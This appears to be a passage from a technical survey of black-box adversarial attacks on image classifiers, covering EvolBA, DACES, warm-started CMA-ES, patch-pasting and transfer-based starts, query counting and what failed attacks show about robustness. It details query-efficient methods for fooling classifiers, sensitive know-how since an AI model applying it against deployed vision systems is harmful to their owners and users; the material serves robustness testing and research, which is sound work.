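HopSkipJump also starts from a misclassified image and uses binary search to move it to the boundary. It then queries the model on many small random changes to that image, adds up the changes that leave it misclassified and subtracts those that restore the correct label. The sum points roughly away from the correct class. The attack steps in that direction, then moves back towards the original image until it reaches the boundary.

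*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) combines this procedure with diagonal CMA-ES. It searches all 150,528 values of a photograph, with P = 1,000 and a population of 117.

**Start image.** EvolBA can start from noise or from a mixture of the original and a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. To make the mixture, it keeps the original's low frequencies, which contain its broad shapes, and takes the fine detail from the fractal. It replaces more and more of the original until the label changes. Tajima and Ono chose fractals because image classifiers tend to be sensitive to fine detail, and because generating a fractal requires no knowledge of the classifier or its training data.

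**Mean update.** Ordinary CMA-ES moves the mean using only the better half of the population. At the decision boundary, this could pull the mean towards the original image and into the region where the classifier's label is correct. EvolBA instead uses every sample and reverses the direction of those that restored the correct label.

Suppose the mean is on the boundary and the search draws four steps. The steps (1, 2) and (−1, 1) leave the image misclassified, while (2, −1) and (−1, −2) restore the correct label. Reversing the last two gives (−2, 1) and (1, 2). With equal weights, the average of the four is (−0.25, 1.5), which points away from the correct class. EvolBA instead weights the steps by rank, moves in the resulting direction and then returns to the boundary, as HopSkipJump does.

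**Jump.** After 1,000 queries, the program can mix fractal detail into the current image, in the hope of escaping a local optimum.

Tajima and Ono attacked 50 photographs on each of four networks. The table gives the mean L2 norm after 30,000 queries. The two versions with a fractal use the same fractal.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolBA from noise | 3.09 | 3.52 | 1.85 | 3.08 |
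| EvolBA, fractal start | 3.06 | 3.67 | 1.85 | 3.17 |
| EvolBA, fractal jump | 3.07 | 3.51 | 1.86 | 2.95 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.28 | 3.07 | 31.48 | 3.37 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.86 | 4.28 | 2.05 | 3.65 |

EvolBA beat the Boundary Attack on every network. It did slightly better than HopSkipJump on VGG-19 and ViT but worse on ResNet-50. The very large difference between EvolBA and HopSkipJump on Inception-v3 probably comes from a fault in that HopSkipJump run, since even the Boundary Attack got down to 2.05 there.

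The fractal start gave an early advantage that didn't last. After 2,000 queries, it had cut the distortion by 23% to 44%, depending on the network, but by 30,000 queries the results were within 5% of those from a noise start. The jump changed the final distortion by at most about 4%. Adaptation mattered less than the initial scale, σ. In preliminary runs on ten images, lowering σ from 0.1 to 0.001 cut the final L2 norm from 19.21 to 2.37, and raising the rank-μ learning rate about a thousandfold cut it only slightly further, to 2.19.

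### DACES and its three-stage querying

DACES (Decision-based Attack via CMA-ES), by Duwe and colleagues, uses diagonal CMA-ES with λ = 23 and minimises the same sum of distance and penalty. On 224 × 224 pixel photographs it searches a 16 × 16 grid in three colours, so n = 768. It starts at the original picture and first enlarges σ until at least one candidate changes the label.

Duwe and colleagues describe DACES as the first study of the original CMA-ES in a label-only attack. EvolBA already sampled a full population in 2024, although it replaced the usual CMA-ES mean update.

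A population is expensive here because every candidate needs its own query. But the attacker can measure distances without querying anything, so DACES sorts the candidates by distance from the original and queries only some of them:

- **One query.** At first, DACES queries only the closest candidate. If that one is misclassified, it assumes that the others are too. This continues until the closest candidate gets the correct label.
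- **Six queries.** From then on, it queries the six closest candidates, a number based on the effective population μ_eff. It penalises those with the correct label and assumes that the other 17 are misclassified.
- **All 23.** If at least three quarters of those six have the correct label, which means five or six of them, DACES queries the whole population. It can later go back to six queries, but never to one.

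Suppose DACES queries six candidates and the classifier labels two correctly. The four misclassified candidates rank first, followed by the 17 unqueried ones in order of distance, and then the two penalised ones. The top eleven candidates have positive weights, so seven unqueried candidates influence the mean. With the weights given earlier for λ = 23, those seven account for 31% of the total weight.

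This is risky, because a candidate further from the original may lie in a different direction and not be misclassified. The error should be small while most of the population is misclassified, and DACES queries every candidate when the closest ones suggest otherwise.

Duwe and colleagues measured how many queries the three-stage strategy saves in the version with bilinear interpolation, which has a population of 21. Querying every candidate would allow 1,428 generations within 30,000 queries. The three-stage strategy allowed 2,575 on average, or 80% more. DACES queried the whole population in 38% of generations and about six candidates in 62%. It queried a single candidate in only 0.6% of generations, though for some images this lasted more than 5,000 generations. A version that always queried every candidate produced larger distortions at nearly all query budgets.

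### What the area under the distortion curve rewards

Duwe and colleagues compared DACES with four other attacks on seven ImageNet networks, three of them adversarially trained. They used 200 images per network and 30,000 queries per image, and averaged DACES over ten random seeds. Their main measure is the area under the curve of distortion against queries:

area = q₁‖δ₁‖₂ + q₂‖δ₂‖₂ + …

where qᵢ is the number of queries spent on step i and ‖δᵢ‖₂ is the distortion at that step. A smaller area is better. Dividing it by 30,000 gives the average distortion over the whole run, which is 4.9 for DACES on ImageNet and 6.2 for HopSkipJump.

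Every query counts equally towards the area, but distortion is much larger early on, so the early queries contribute a disproportionate share. For example, an attack that stays at a distortion of 20 for 1,000 queries and then at 2 for the other 29,000 has an area of 20,000 + 58,000 = 78,000. A second attack that stays at 20 for 4,000 queries and then at 1 for the other 26,000 has an area of 80,000 + 26,000 = 106,000, so it scores worse, although its final image has half the distortion. The area suits a tester who may have to stop at any moment, but the final distortion is more useful to someone who can use all 30,000 queries.

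The table gives averages over the seven ImageNet networks. The distortions are medians over the images on each network. Triangle Attack uses the geometry of triangles formed by the original and successive adversarial images. CGBA-H is a variant of the attack in *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023), which searches for the boundary along a semicircle instead of a straight line.

| Attack | Area | L2 at 1,000 queries | L2 at 10,000 | L2 at 30,000 |
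|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES, nearest-neighbour | 146,325 | 20.08 | 2.38 | 1.58 |
| DACES, bilinear | 171,623 | 21.19 | 2.94 | 1.76 |
| HopSkipJump | 186,050 | 21.95 | 4.35 | 2.67 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 255,207 | 41.98 | 3.84 | 1.76 |
| Triangle Attack | 257,215 | 8.91 | 6.12 | 5.46 |
| CGBA-H | 303,547 | 19.67 | 7.38 | 3.77 |

The Evolutionary Attack ends with the same distortion as the bilinear version of DACES, but its area is almost 50% larger because it starts so far from the original image. Triangle Attack's area doesn't show that it is by far the best choice for 1,000 queries and the worst for 30,000.

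Nearest-neighbour interpolation gave DACES a 15% smaller area than bilinear interpolation, and the area was smaller on all seven networks. The difference was 23% on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 3% on the vision transformer. On the four ordinary networks, bilinear interpolation produced less distortion after 1,000 queries, so a tester limited to about that many queries might prefer it. Duwe and colleagues show a bilinear perturbation made on a 14 × 14 grid and a nearest-neighbour one made on a 16 × 16 grid, so the comparison may reflect grid size as well as interpolation.

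### Where DACES leads and where it doesn't

DACES has the smallest area on the four ResNets, including the two adversarially trained ones. CGBA-H has the smallest on both versions of VGG-16 and on ViT, where its area of 103,177 is less than half that of DACES. CGBA-H's average is poor mainly because of the ResNets, and the adversarially trained ResNet-101 alone accounts for about a third of it.

CGBA-H's results on the ResNets may understate how well the method works. Reza and colleagues designed plain CGBA for untargeted attacks and CGBA-H for targeted ones, where the boundary tends to curve more. Duwe and colleagues ran untargeted attacks but used only CGBA-H, because plain CGBA failed in most cases. In their tests on ResNet-50, CGBA-H's distortion after 10,000 queries was 3.5 times HopSkipJump's. Xu and colleagues found the opposite on Inception-v4, where distortion was 4.10 for CGBA-H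 and 11.65 for HopSkipJump. The networks differ, but such a large reversal suggests the implementation or settings also affected the results.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, DACES had an average area of 40,819, worse than HopSkipJump's 36,100 and CGBA-H's 32,021. The gap between DACES and HopSkipJump was much larger on the two ResNets and VGG-16, where HopSkipJump's areas were between 5,470 and 6,338 and those of DACES were all above 20,000. The averages understate this gap because HopSkipJump lost its lead on ViT, which takes enlarged images and has far larger areas that dominate the average. CGBA-H had the smallest average area but more distortion than either rival after 30,000 queries.

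Duwe and colleagues used a coarse grid for DACES on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100, while HopSkipJump searched all the pixels on ImageNet. The ranking of the two methods reversed between the datasets, which suggests that the grid accounts for much of DACES's lead over HopSkipJump on large photographs. QEBA's results support this explanation, since searching a smaller space cut HopSkipJump's distortion by two thirds in Xu and colleagues' test. Comparing DACES with QEBA would be a better test of what CMA-ES adds.

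Tuning also favoured DACES. Duwe and colleagues chose its population size, learning rates and grid with an automatic tool set to minimise the area under the curve, the same measure they report. The other attacks ran with their published settings. The tuned settings did, however, carry over to new images. When Duwe and colleagues tested another 800 photographs on four of the networks, the average area was within 0.3% of the original result.

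DACES is still a useful addition to the other attacks. For each image, Duwe and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that any of the five attacks had found. The average L2 norm of these perturbations was 1.44, and leaving out DACES raised it by 57%, to 2.26. Much of that increase comes from the adversarially trained ResNet-101, and the increase is 23% when that network is excluded. CGBA-H found the closest adversarial image for 530 of the 1,400 combinations of image and network, and DACES for 500. A tester with enough queries would therefore do better to run both.

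Duwe and colleagues left several newer attacks out of their comparison, including the method in *TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), which they cite, and Xu and colleagues' ray search.

### Running time

DACES took 25.0 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics processor. CGBA-H was the next fastest at 75.2 seconds, followed by Triangle Attack at 126.0 and the Evolutionary Attack at 300.5. The interpolation method made almost no difference.

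A population helps because a GPU can classify a whole generation in one batch, so DACES needs only one run of the network per generation. The Evolutionary Attack tries one image at a time, so its 30,000 queries take 30,000 runs. HopSkipJump's original program runs on a CPU, where it took 4,743 seconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 4,332 for DACES.

The advantage is smaller on CIFAR-100, where DACES averaged 23.6 seconds and CGBA-H 23.8. CGBA-H was at least about twice as fast on the two ResNets and VGG-16, but DACES was fast enough on ViT to offset this. These times also apply only to a tester who runs the network locally. Against a web service that limits queries per minute, 30,000 queries take about as long with any of these attacks.

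## Starting from a cheaper search, and the effect on convergence time

CMA-ES can use thousands of queries to find roughly where to search and how large a step to take. A warm start gets this information from a source that needs fewer queries, such as a quick search with fewer variables or a network that the attacker owns. The number of queries saved depends on what the first search passes on, and a badly chosen step size can lose most of the saving in the first generation.

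### What a cheap search can pass on

The simplest way to warm-start CMA-ES is to give it a single image from the earlier search. That image's perturbation becomes the starting mean m, so the first samples surround that image instead of the original.

The attacker can also use the earlier search to set the scale of σ, for example from the size of the steps that were still succeeding when that search stopped. Without an earlier search, σ has to come from a rule of thumb. Willmott and colleagues used 0.6ε in most of their attacks, which is 0.03 when ε is 0.05. This matches Hansen's advice to use 0.3 times the width of the search interval, since the interval from −ε to ε is 2ε wide.

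The attacker can estimate the covariance matrix C from a set of good candidates, but not from a single image, because one point has no spread. If the initial search logged its queries and the classifier's outputs, the log already contains such a set, and using it requires no new queries.

### WS-CMA-ES

In *Warm Starting CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nomura, Watanabe and colleagues (2021) give a method for estimating the whole starting distribution from old solutions. They tested it on simple mathematical functions and on hyperparameters (settings such as a network's learning rate), but not on image attacks.

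The method, WS-CMA-ES, needs N solutions that an earlier search has scored on a related problem, called the source task. In the notation used here, it works as follows:

1. Sort the N solutions by F and keep the best fraction γ. Call the number kept K.
2. Place a small spherical normal distribution with standard deviation α around each of the K solutions, and average these distributions. The result estimates where good solutions are likely to lie.
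3. Replace this average with the single normal distribution that fits it best:

m = (1/K) · Σ δᵢ

σ²C = α²I + (1/K) · Σ (δᵢ − m)(δᵢ − m)ᵀ

4. Run CMA-ES from this m, σ and C in the usual way.

"Fits best" means that it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. The term α²I prevents the distribution from having zero variance in directions where the kept solutions agree. A diagonal version uses only each variable's variance, plus α². Nomura and colleagues set both α and γ to 0.1.

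In the earlier example with the cat picture, the three best candidates had perturbations of (0.075, −0.050), (0.025, −0.075) and (0.050, 0.025). The formulas give a new mean of (0.050, −0.033), where the loss for "fox" is 1.77, compared with 2.30 for the original picture. With α = 0.02, the standard deviations of the two pixel changes are 0.029 and 0.047, and their correlation is 0.16.

The correlation has the wrong sign, because moving the two pixels in opposite directions lowers the loss. The ordinary CMA-ES update gave the correct sign from the same three candidates. CMA-ES measures each step from the old mean, so it stretches the cloud in the direction of improvement. WS-CMA-ES measures from the new mean, so its C reflects only how the good solutions differ from one another. Candidates from one early generation can therefore give a useful mean but a misleading C.

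On an image, C also gets very little information. If a log of 100 queries contains ten good solutions, they can increase the variance in at most nine directions, so in a search over 768 variables the other 759 keep the variance α². The published α is also too large for pixel changes. With α = 0.1, samples on a 784-pixel digit lie at least about 2.8 from the mean, twice as far as with σ = 0.05.

### When the old problem is not similar enough

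A warm start helps only if good solutions to the old problem lie near good solutions to the new one. Nomura and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call γ-similarity:

s = D(P₀‖P₂) − D(P₁‖P₂)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and P₁ and P₂ describe where good solutions to the source task and the new task lie, respectively. P₀ is the distribution that CMA-ES would start from with no information. If s is positive, the solutions to the source task are a better guide than the default start.

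Suppose there is one variable between 0 and 1, and its good values in the new task follow a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1. The default start has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, so its divergence from that distribution is 1.31. If the old task's good values have mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1, their divergence is 0.5. The difference between the two divergences, s, is then 0.81, so the warm start should help. If the old mean is 0.8 instead, the divergence is 2.0 and s is −0.69, so the default start is better.

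An attacker cannot calculate s beforehand, because P₂ describes the solutions that the search is supposed to find. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining why a warm start worked or failed than for deciding whether to use one. Nomura and colleagues say that the method still needs a way to detect a poor match and return to ordinary CMA-ES.

They checked the measure on two functions of two variables, moving the optimum of the source task away from that of the new task. Across 20 runs per setting, the warm start helped more when s was higher and less when it was lower. When the optima were far apart, WS-CMA-ES did worse than ordinary CMA-ES.

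Reusing the final distribution of an earlier CMA-ES run was the best method when the two tasks were identical, but it performed much worse when they differed. The earlier run had narrowed the distribution around the old optimum, so the new run took a long time to move away from it. An attacker who reuses a distribution from another image or classifier should expect the same problem.

In the hyperparameter experiments, the source task was either the same learning problem with a tenth of the data or a different dataset. The searches covered six to ten variables and started from 100 randomly chosen settings. Over 12 runs, WS-CMA-ES found better settings than ordinary CMA-ES within about 25 evaluations when the source task used a tenth of the data, and within about 30 when it used a different dataset. Much of the early gain came from the starting distribution itself, since sampling from it without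 updating it also beat ordinary CMA-ES early on.

Those figures leave out the 100 evaluations on the source task. That is reasonable if the results already exist, or if training on a tenth of the data takes much less computation than training on all of it. In an image attack, however, each query to the target classifier counts equally in either stage. The method would save queries only if it shortened the second stage by more than 100 queries, or if the old solutions came from a local network.

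### An estimate of the saving

To estimate how much a closer start can save, consider a round bowl, where F is the squared distance to a single best perturbation. Arnold (2007), in *Foundations of Real-Valued Evolutionary Algorithms*, gives the best average progress of a (1+1)-ES on such a bowl when n is large. At distance R from the optimum, each evaluation reduces R by at most about 0.202R/n. Cutting the distance to a tenth therefore takes

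n · ln 10 / 0.202

evaluations. For n = 3,072, that is about 35,000. If a warm start begins ten times closer to the optimum, it saves these 35,000 evaluations minus the cost of finding the start.

This best case requires σ to stay at 1.224R/n, shrinking in proportion to the distance R. The search has no access to R, so it has to adapt σ based on its successes and failures. *The Quantum Sphere* (Shir, 2026) gives almost the same maximum rate, 0.2025, and a rate of 0.1879 when one attempt in five succeeds. The one-fifth rule therefore reduces the speed by only about 7% once σ has reached the right value.

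Jebalia, Auger and Liardet (2007) proved in *Log-linear Convergence and Optimal Bounds for the (1 + 1)-ES* that this kind of search can at best shrink the distance by a constant factor per evaluation, on average. *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) uses the bound that the logarithm of the distance falls by at most 1/n per evaluation on average, which holds for practically any objective. The table shows how many evaluations a tenfold reduction takes at each of these rates.

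| Variables searched | Best rate on a round bowl | One attempt in five succeeding | General lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 8,800 | 9,400 | 1,800 |
| 3,072 | 35,000 | 37,600 | 7,100 |
| 150,528 | 1.7 million | 1.8 million | 350,000 |

Real objectives are often harder to optimize than a round bowl. Arnold reports that for some functions that curve much more sharply in certain directions than in others, the number of steps grows in proportion to the ratio between the curvatures. Averaging several parents doesn't change the estimate much, because averaging with equal weights and large populations is about as efficient per evaluation as the (1+1)-ES.

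With 768 variables, DACES, the label-only attack described in the previous section, cut the L2 norm from 20.08 after 1,000 queries to 2.38 after 10,000, a factor of 8.4. That took 9,000 queries, close to the formula's estimate of about 8,100. The agreement may be partly luck, since DACES is a different algorithm and the L2 norm measures distance from the original image rather than from the best perturbation. Over the next 20,000 queries the norm fell only to 1.58, because an adversarial image can't get arbitrarily close to a correctly classified original.

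By the same estimate, a first stage that uses a (1+1)-ES with the same 3,072 variables and the same objective saves nothing, because it also needs 35,000 evaluations to get ten times closer to the optimum. The first stage needs an advantage over the second, such as fewer variables. If it searches an 8 × 8 grid in three colours, n is 192 and a tenfold reduction in distance takes about 2,200 evaluations. This would save almost 33,000 evaluations, but only if the coarse grid contains a perturbation that close to the optimum, and it often won't.

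### Why any misclassified image is an easier target

An attacker who wants any misclassified image can stop anywhere past the decision boundary, whereas the bowl has only one best point. Such an attack can take very few queries from a cold start. As described earlier, a single pattern of tiled noise is often enough, and CMA-ES needed a median of 21 queries on ResNet-50 with 3,072 variables, so a warm start could not save anywhere near 35,000 queries there.

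A straight slope is a better model here than a bowl. On a slope, only movement in one direction matters, and Arnold gives the average progress of a (1+1)-ES as σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ per evaluation. This rate doesn't depend on n. If the boundary is 1.0 away along the slope and σ is 0.05, the search needs about 50 evaluations to reach it. With a warm start nine tenths of the way there, it needs about five.

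The slope model does not account for distortion. About half of the 50 steps succeed, and each successful step adds a random sideways movement of about 2.77 in the L2 norm. After 25 successful steps, the sideways part is about 13.9, while the useful part is 1.0. If the attacker wants a small perturbation as well as a wrong label, the search has to remove that excess, and the number of variables matters again. Warm starts should therefore save the most in targeted attacks and in label-only attacks that keep reducing the distortion after the first success.

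### How σ can waste a good start

Suppose that a cheap search has found a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 on a small colour photograph. The attacker uses it as the mean but leaves σ at 0.05. With 3,072 variables, the samples lie about 2.77 from the mean. Since the random part is nearly perpendicular to the starting perturbation, their distance from the original image is

√(0.5² + 2.77²) = 2.81

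A cold start would have given 2.77, so the new samples are slightly further from the original than if the first search had never run. The small perturbation from that search is lost in the noise.

If the classifier loss is close to linear, most of the noise has little effect on it, so the search may keep its progress in loss and many samples may keep the wrong label. But an attacker who stops at the first success receives an image with 5.6 times the distortion of the one the initial search had already found. The attacker should save the starting image and replace it only with a misclassified image that is closer to the original.

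σ has to be about 0.009 to keep the random part no longer than the starting perturbation. CMA-ES will eventually reduce σ by itself, but with the default settings for 3,072 variables and a population of 28, σ can fall by at most 0.33% per generation. Going from 0.05 to 0.009 therefore takes at least 525 generations, or nearly 15,000 queries.

For a (1+1)-ES, the number of evaluations needed to correct σ after a warm start depends on the adaptation rule. Suppose σ was ideal for the cold start and the warm start is ten times closer to the optimum. On a round bowl, only about one attempt in two billion would then succeed. Meunier and colleagues' version cuts σ by 16% after each failure, so about a dozen failures bring it back to a useful size. Arnold gives a slower version, in which the cut per failure is inversely proportional to n. With 3,072 variables, this version needs roughly 35,000 failures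 before one attempt in five succeeds, which is about as many evaluations as the warm start was supposed to save.

Setting σ too low can trap the search near its starting point. With σ = 0.001 on a 784-pixel digit, samples lie only 0.028 from the mean. If the starting image is in a shallow valley of F, every sample is in the same valley, and the search settles at the bottom even if a much better perturbation lies a short distance away. On a steady slope, σ can grow, but at the 1.1% per generation calculated earlier, a tenfold increase takes about 210 generations, or 4,800 queries. In a label-only attack, a tiny σ may also leave all the samples on one side of the boundary, so the labels don't show which way to move.

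### DACES searches for a step size first

Duwe and colleagues deal with this in DACES by searching for σ before they start the ordinary updates. They leave the mean at the original image. After each generation with too few misclassified samples, they multiply σ by exp(e), where e is a setting they tuned with the others. Once enough samples are misclassified, CMA-ES begins to update the mean and σ normally. The first stage mainly provides a scale, along with a generation that has crossed the boundary.

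For the nearest-neighbour version on ImageNet, tuning gave an initial σ of 0.085 and an e of 0.40, so σ grows by 49% each generation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, samples in the first three generations lie at distances of about 33, 49 and 73 from the original before any clipping. On ResNet-50, the first misclassified sample always appeared within three generations, so this stage took at most 69 queries, a small fraction of the 30,000 in a full run.

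If e is too small, the search may never reach the boundary. An e that is too large puts the first adversarial image further from the original than necessary, which is less serious because CMA-ES can still reduce the distortion afterwards. Duwe and colleagues therefore penalised settings that produced no adversarial image during tuning.

The description of the stopping rule is slightly inconsistent. The pseudocode keeps enlarging σ while at least 95% of the samples have the correct label, but according to the text, one misclassified sample in a population of 23 is enough to stop. With one misclassified sample, the share with the correct label is 22/23, or 0.957, so the pseudocode continues. It stops only with two, when the share falls to 21/23, or 0.913. To match the text, the threshold would have to be above 0.957. The program may use a different value from the printed one. If it follows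 the pseudocode, it usually runs an extra generation at a σ that is 49% larger.

The researchers tested the effect of the initial search in an ablation, removing one component at a time. They used the version with bilinear interpolation and 200 photographs for each of four ordinary ImageNet networks. With the initial search, distortion was lower up to about 10,000 queries. After that, the version without it performed about as well, except that it found no adversarial image for up to three of the 200 photographs. The initial search therefore gives a faster start and fewer failures, but not a better final image. The comparison used only one random seed, so a difference of three photographs is weak evidence, but such failures are expected when all the first samples keep the correct label.

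### Pasting part of another picture

A targeted label-only attack usually starts from a picture of the target class and moves it towards the original. Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, replaced the full picture with a small part of it. For example, to get a photograph of a water bottle classified as a lion, their program cuts the most important region out of a picture of a lion and blends it into the photograph.

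A local network identifies the important region. The program produces 50 versions with different patches, sizes and positions, and sorts them by L2 distance from the original, which takes no queries. It then submits them in order until one receives the target label. One of the first ten usually works.

Diehl and colleagues used these starting images in a version of the Boundary Attack, which walks randomly along the decision boundary. They attacked Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and random target labels. An attack succeeded when the L2 norm fell below 25.89, an average change of about 5% of the brightness range. The query counts include the queries used to find the starting image.

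| Start and settings | Success within 500 queries | Within 2,500 | Within 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest full picture of the target class | 4% | 25% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patch | 29% | 63% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patch, attack retuned | 32% | 74% | 96% | 1,028 |

Changing the start cut the median by 72%. The 81% reduction in the paper's abstract also includes the effect of retuning the attack, which Diehl and colleagues did not do for the ordinary start, so 72% is a better measure of the new start's effect.

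Part of this gain comes from having fewer pixels to search. The attack concentrates on pixels that differ from the original image, and starting from a patch changes only some pixels, while starting from a full picture changes nearly all. A start that changed every pixel might therefore save less, even at the same distance from the original.

The success threshold is also so generous that some pasted images were already below it, and the attack succeeded with its first query. Diehl and colleagues concede that an image that visibly contains both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial just because the classifier names the dog. Much of the early advantage may come from images that still show a recognisable part of the target. The advantage could be smaller at a stricter threshold, as it was for EvolBA, whose fractal start lost almost all of its lead by 30,000 queries.

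### Starting from an image made on a local network

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) provide the most useful evidence on evolution strategies in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, because one of the two searches they warm-started was the natural evolution strategy of Ilyas and colleagues. They first ran a gradient attack on several local networks and submitted the resulting image to the target classifier. If that image failed, they started the black-box search from it. They still measured the L∞ limit from the original photograph, so the warm start did not allow larger changes.

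This can save queries in two ways. Some local images fool the target on the first query, while others fail but still give the search a better starting point. Suya and colleagues report these effects separately. The table gives their results for the natural evolution strategy, averaged over five runs. Each cell in the last two columns shows the average number of queries per adversarial image, first with a cold start and then with a warm start. The attacks on ordinary networks were targeted, and those on adversarially trained networks were untargeted.

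| Target network | Local images that worked immediately | All images | Without those that worked immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 62.8% | 3,284 → 1,000 | 8,254 → 3,376 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 63.6% | 1,091 → 340 | 1,632 → 934 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.4% | 18,797 → 14,430 | 19,030 → 14,939 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.1% | 83,881 → 69,275 | 164,302 → 160,625 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 10.1% | 7,371 → 7,317 | 9,932 → 9,977 |

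On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the warm start saved 69% of queries overall but 43% on images that still needed a search. The images that needed no search after the warm start tended to be easy ones, since leaving them out raises the cold-start average from 1,091 to 1,632 queries. Counting them as successes of the warm-started search would exaggerate how much faster that search is.

On ImageNet, few local images worked immediately, so almost all of the saving of about a fifth came from better starting points. Suya and colleagues give a limit of 10,000 queries per image for this test, but that cannot be right because the average number of queries is higher and every attack succeeded.

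Warm starts saved fewer queries when the local networks and the target had been trained differently. Against adversarially trained targets, starting from images made on ordinary local networks saved less than 4% of queries, except with the natural evolution strategy on MNIST, where it saved about 17% overall but only 2% when a search was still necessary. When Suya and colleagues used local networks that had also been through adversarial training, the saving on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network rose from 0.7% to 32.1%, and the share of local images that worked immediately rose from 10.1% to 40.7%. Using these local networks against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network reduced the saving from 68.9% to 31.2%. An attacker who doesn't know how the owner trained the classifier therefore can't be sure which local networks to use.

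In attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with AutoZOOM, the other search in the study, the original photograph was a better starting point than the local image in 269 of 1,000 cases. With one extra query, the attacker can submit both images and start from the one with the lower loss, although a lower starting loss doesn't guarantee a shorter search.

The study also suggests that adversarial images made on a local network transfer to the target more easily than the local network's gradients do. The two networks' gradients were almost perpendicular, even though images made with the local gradients were often useful starting points. Stretching C along a local gradient would therefore be risky, because the target's loss may not fall in that direction. Suya and colleagues didn't test this with CMA-ES, and they mention other work that used local gradients successfully in untargeted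 attacks.

### A simple evolutionary search followed by CMA-ES

No published test appears to have used a genetic algorithm, a hill climb or a (1+1)-ES to find a starting image and then continued from it with CMA-ES. Meunier and colleagues came close by running both a (1+1)-ES and CMA-ES on the same photographs, but they started each from a mean of zero with σ = 1 and C = I. The genetic algorithm in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* starts from random latent vectors and does not pass its results to another search.

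Starting CMA-ES from the result of a (1+1)-ES may be worth trying because the (1+1)-ES often solves easy images in fewer queries, while CMA-ES solves more of the hard ones. When the simple search fails, its last perturbation may still be a better start than zero. CMA-ES would need a different σ from the one the simple search ended with. On a round bowl, the best σ for a (1+1)-ES is 1.224R/n. Arnold's formula for averaging the best 11 of 23 candidates gives a larger value, about 8.8R/n, because averaging cancels much of the sideways noise and makes larger steps worthwhile.

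A σ copied from the (1+1)-ES would therefore be five to seven times too small for CMA-ES. On a 784-pixel digit, CMA-ES would need about 3,500 queries to increase σ fivefold at a growth of 1.1% per generation. Multiplying σ by five at the handover uses no queries. A genetic algorithm has no σ, but the spread of its population gives a rough scale, provided that its candidates haven't all become nearly identical.

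A warm start could also make the result worse. If the simple search is stuck because its perturbation has reached the distortion limit in many pixels, CMA-ES starts with those pixels already at the limit. With the tanh substitution, further changes to the search variables barely move a pixel that is close to the limit, so starting from zero might be faster. Theory isn't a reliable guide for a real classifier, and it would take an experiment to find out how often a warm start helps or hurts.

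### Counting the queries fairly

A comparison with a cold start should count every query in both the initial search and the CMA-ES stage that follows. Suppose CMA-ES needs 4,500 queries from a cold start and 3,000 after an initial search that uses 2,000. The CMA-ES stage is a third shorter, but the whole attack uses 5,000 queries, 11% more than the cold start. Work on a local network needs no queries to the target, but it takes computing time and may need training data, which a study should report separately.

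Both methods also have to reach the same distortion, because a warm-started search that stops at an L2 norm of 3 hasn't beaten a cold one that takes longer and reaches 1. Experimenters can record how many queries each method takes to get below several fixed norms, such as 10, 3 and 1. In the DACES ablation, the version with the initial search was ahead at 2,000 queries, but by 20,000 the two versions differed little except in the number of failures.

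Experimenters should run both stages for each random seed. If they run the first search once and reuse its best image for every CMA-ES run, their results leave out the risk that the first search finds a poor starting image. They should also include in the results the images on which the first stage failed, and count all the queries it used on them.

The most informative test would compare CMA-ES alone, the initial search alone and the two combined, using the same total budget, images, tiles and distortion limit, and equal effort on tuning. Testing the initial search alone matters because the attack may not need CMA-ES. Two further runs, one passing only the image to CMA-ES and the other only σ, would show which of them shortens the CMA-ES search.

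## What evolutionary search can show about a classifier's robustness

A misclassified image found by the search is proof of an error, and anyone with access to the classifier can check it with one query. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because it may have missed an adversarial image.

### Successes and failures

Suppose a search turns a handwritten "4" into an image that the classifier labels "9" but people still read as a 4, at an L2 distance of 1.4 from the original. The smallest distortion that fools the classifier on this picture is then at most 1.4, but it could be far lower. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that scores each gradient attack by how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks tested. That best result, which the paper treats as an empirical reference, is also only an upper bound on the true minimum.

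Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the distortion limit. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack fools it on 300 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 60%. A better attack can only lower this upper bound. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack works.

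A mathematical proof occasionally supplies the missing lower bound on robust accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a network for handwritten digits with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its developers had reported 96.38% from their own attacks, and Croce and Hein's stronger attacks lowered this to 93.96%. Only 64 of the 10,000 test images were then neither proven robust nor successfully attacked.

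Without such a proof, a failed search may only mean that the budget was too small. If 10,000 independent random perturbations all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 such perturbations fool the classifier, but adversarial images can easily be rarer than that.

The grid can also make success impossible. In the earlier 4 × 4 picture with an L∞ limit of 0.04, an attack that changes pixels separately can succeed, but a search over 2 × 2 tiles would fail however many queries it used. Meunier and colleagues' attack on a defended network also succeeded more often with a finer grid.

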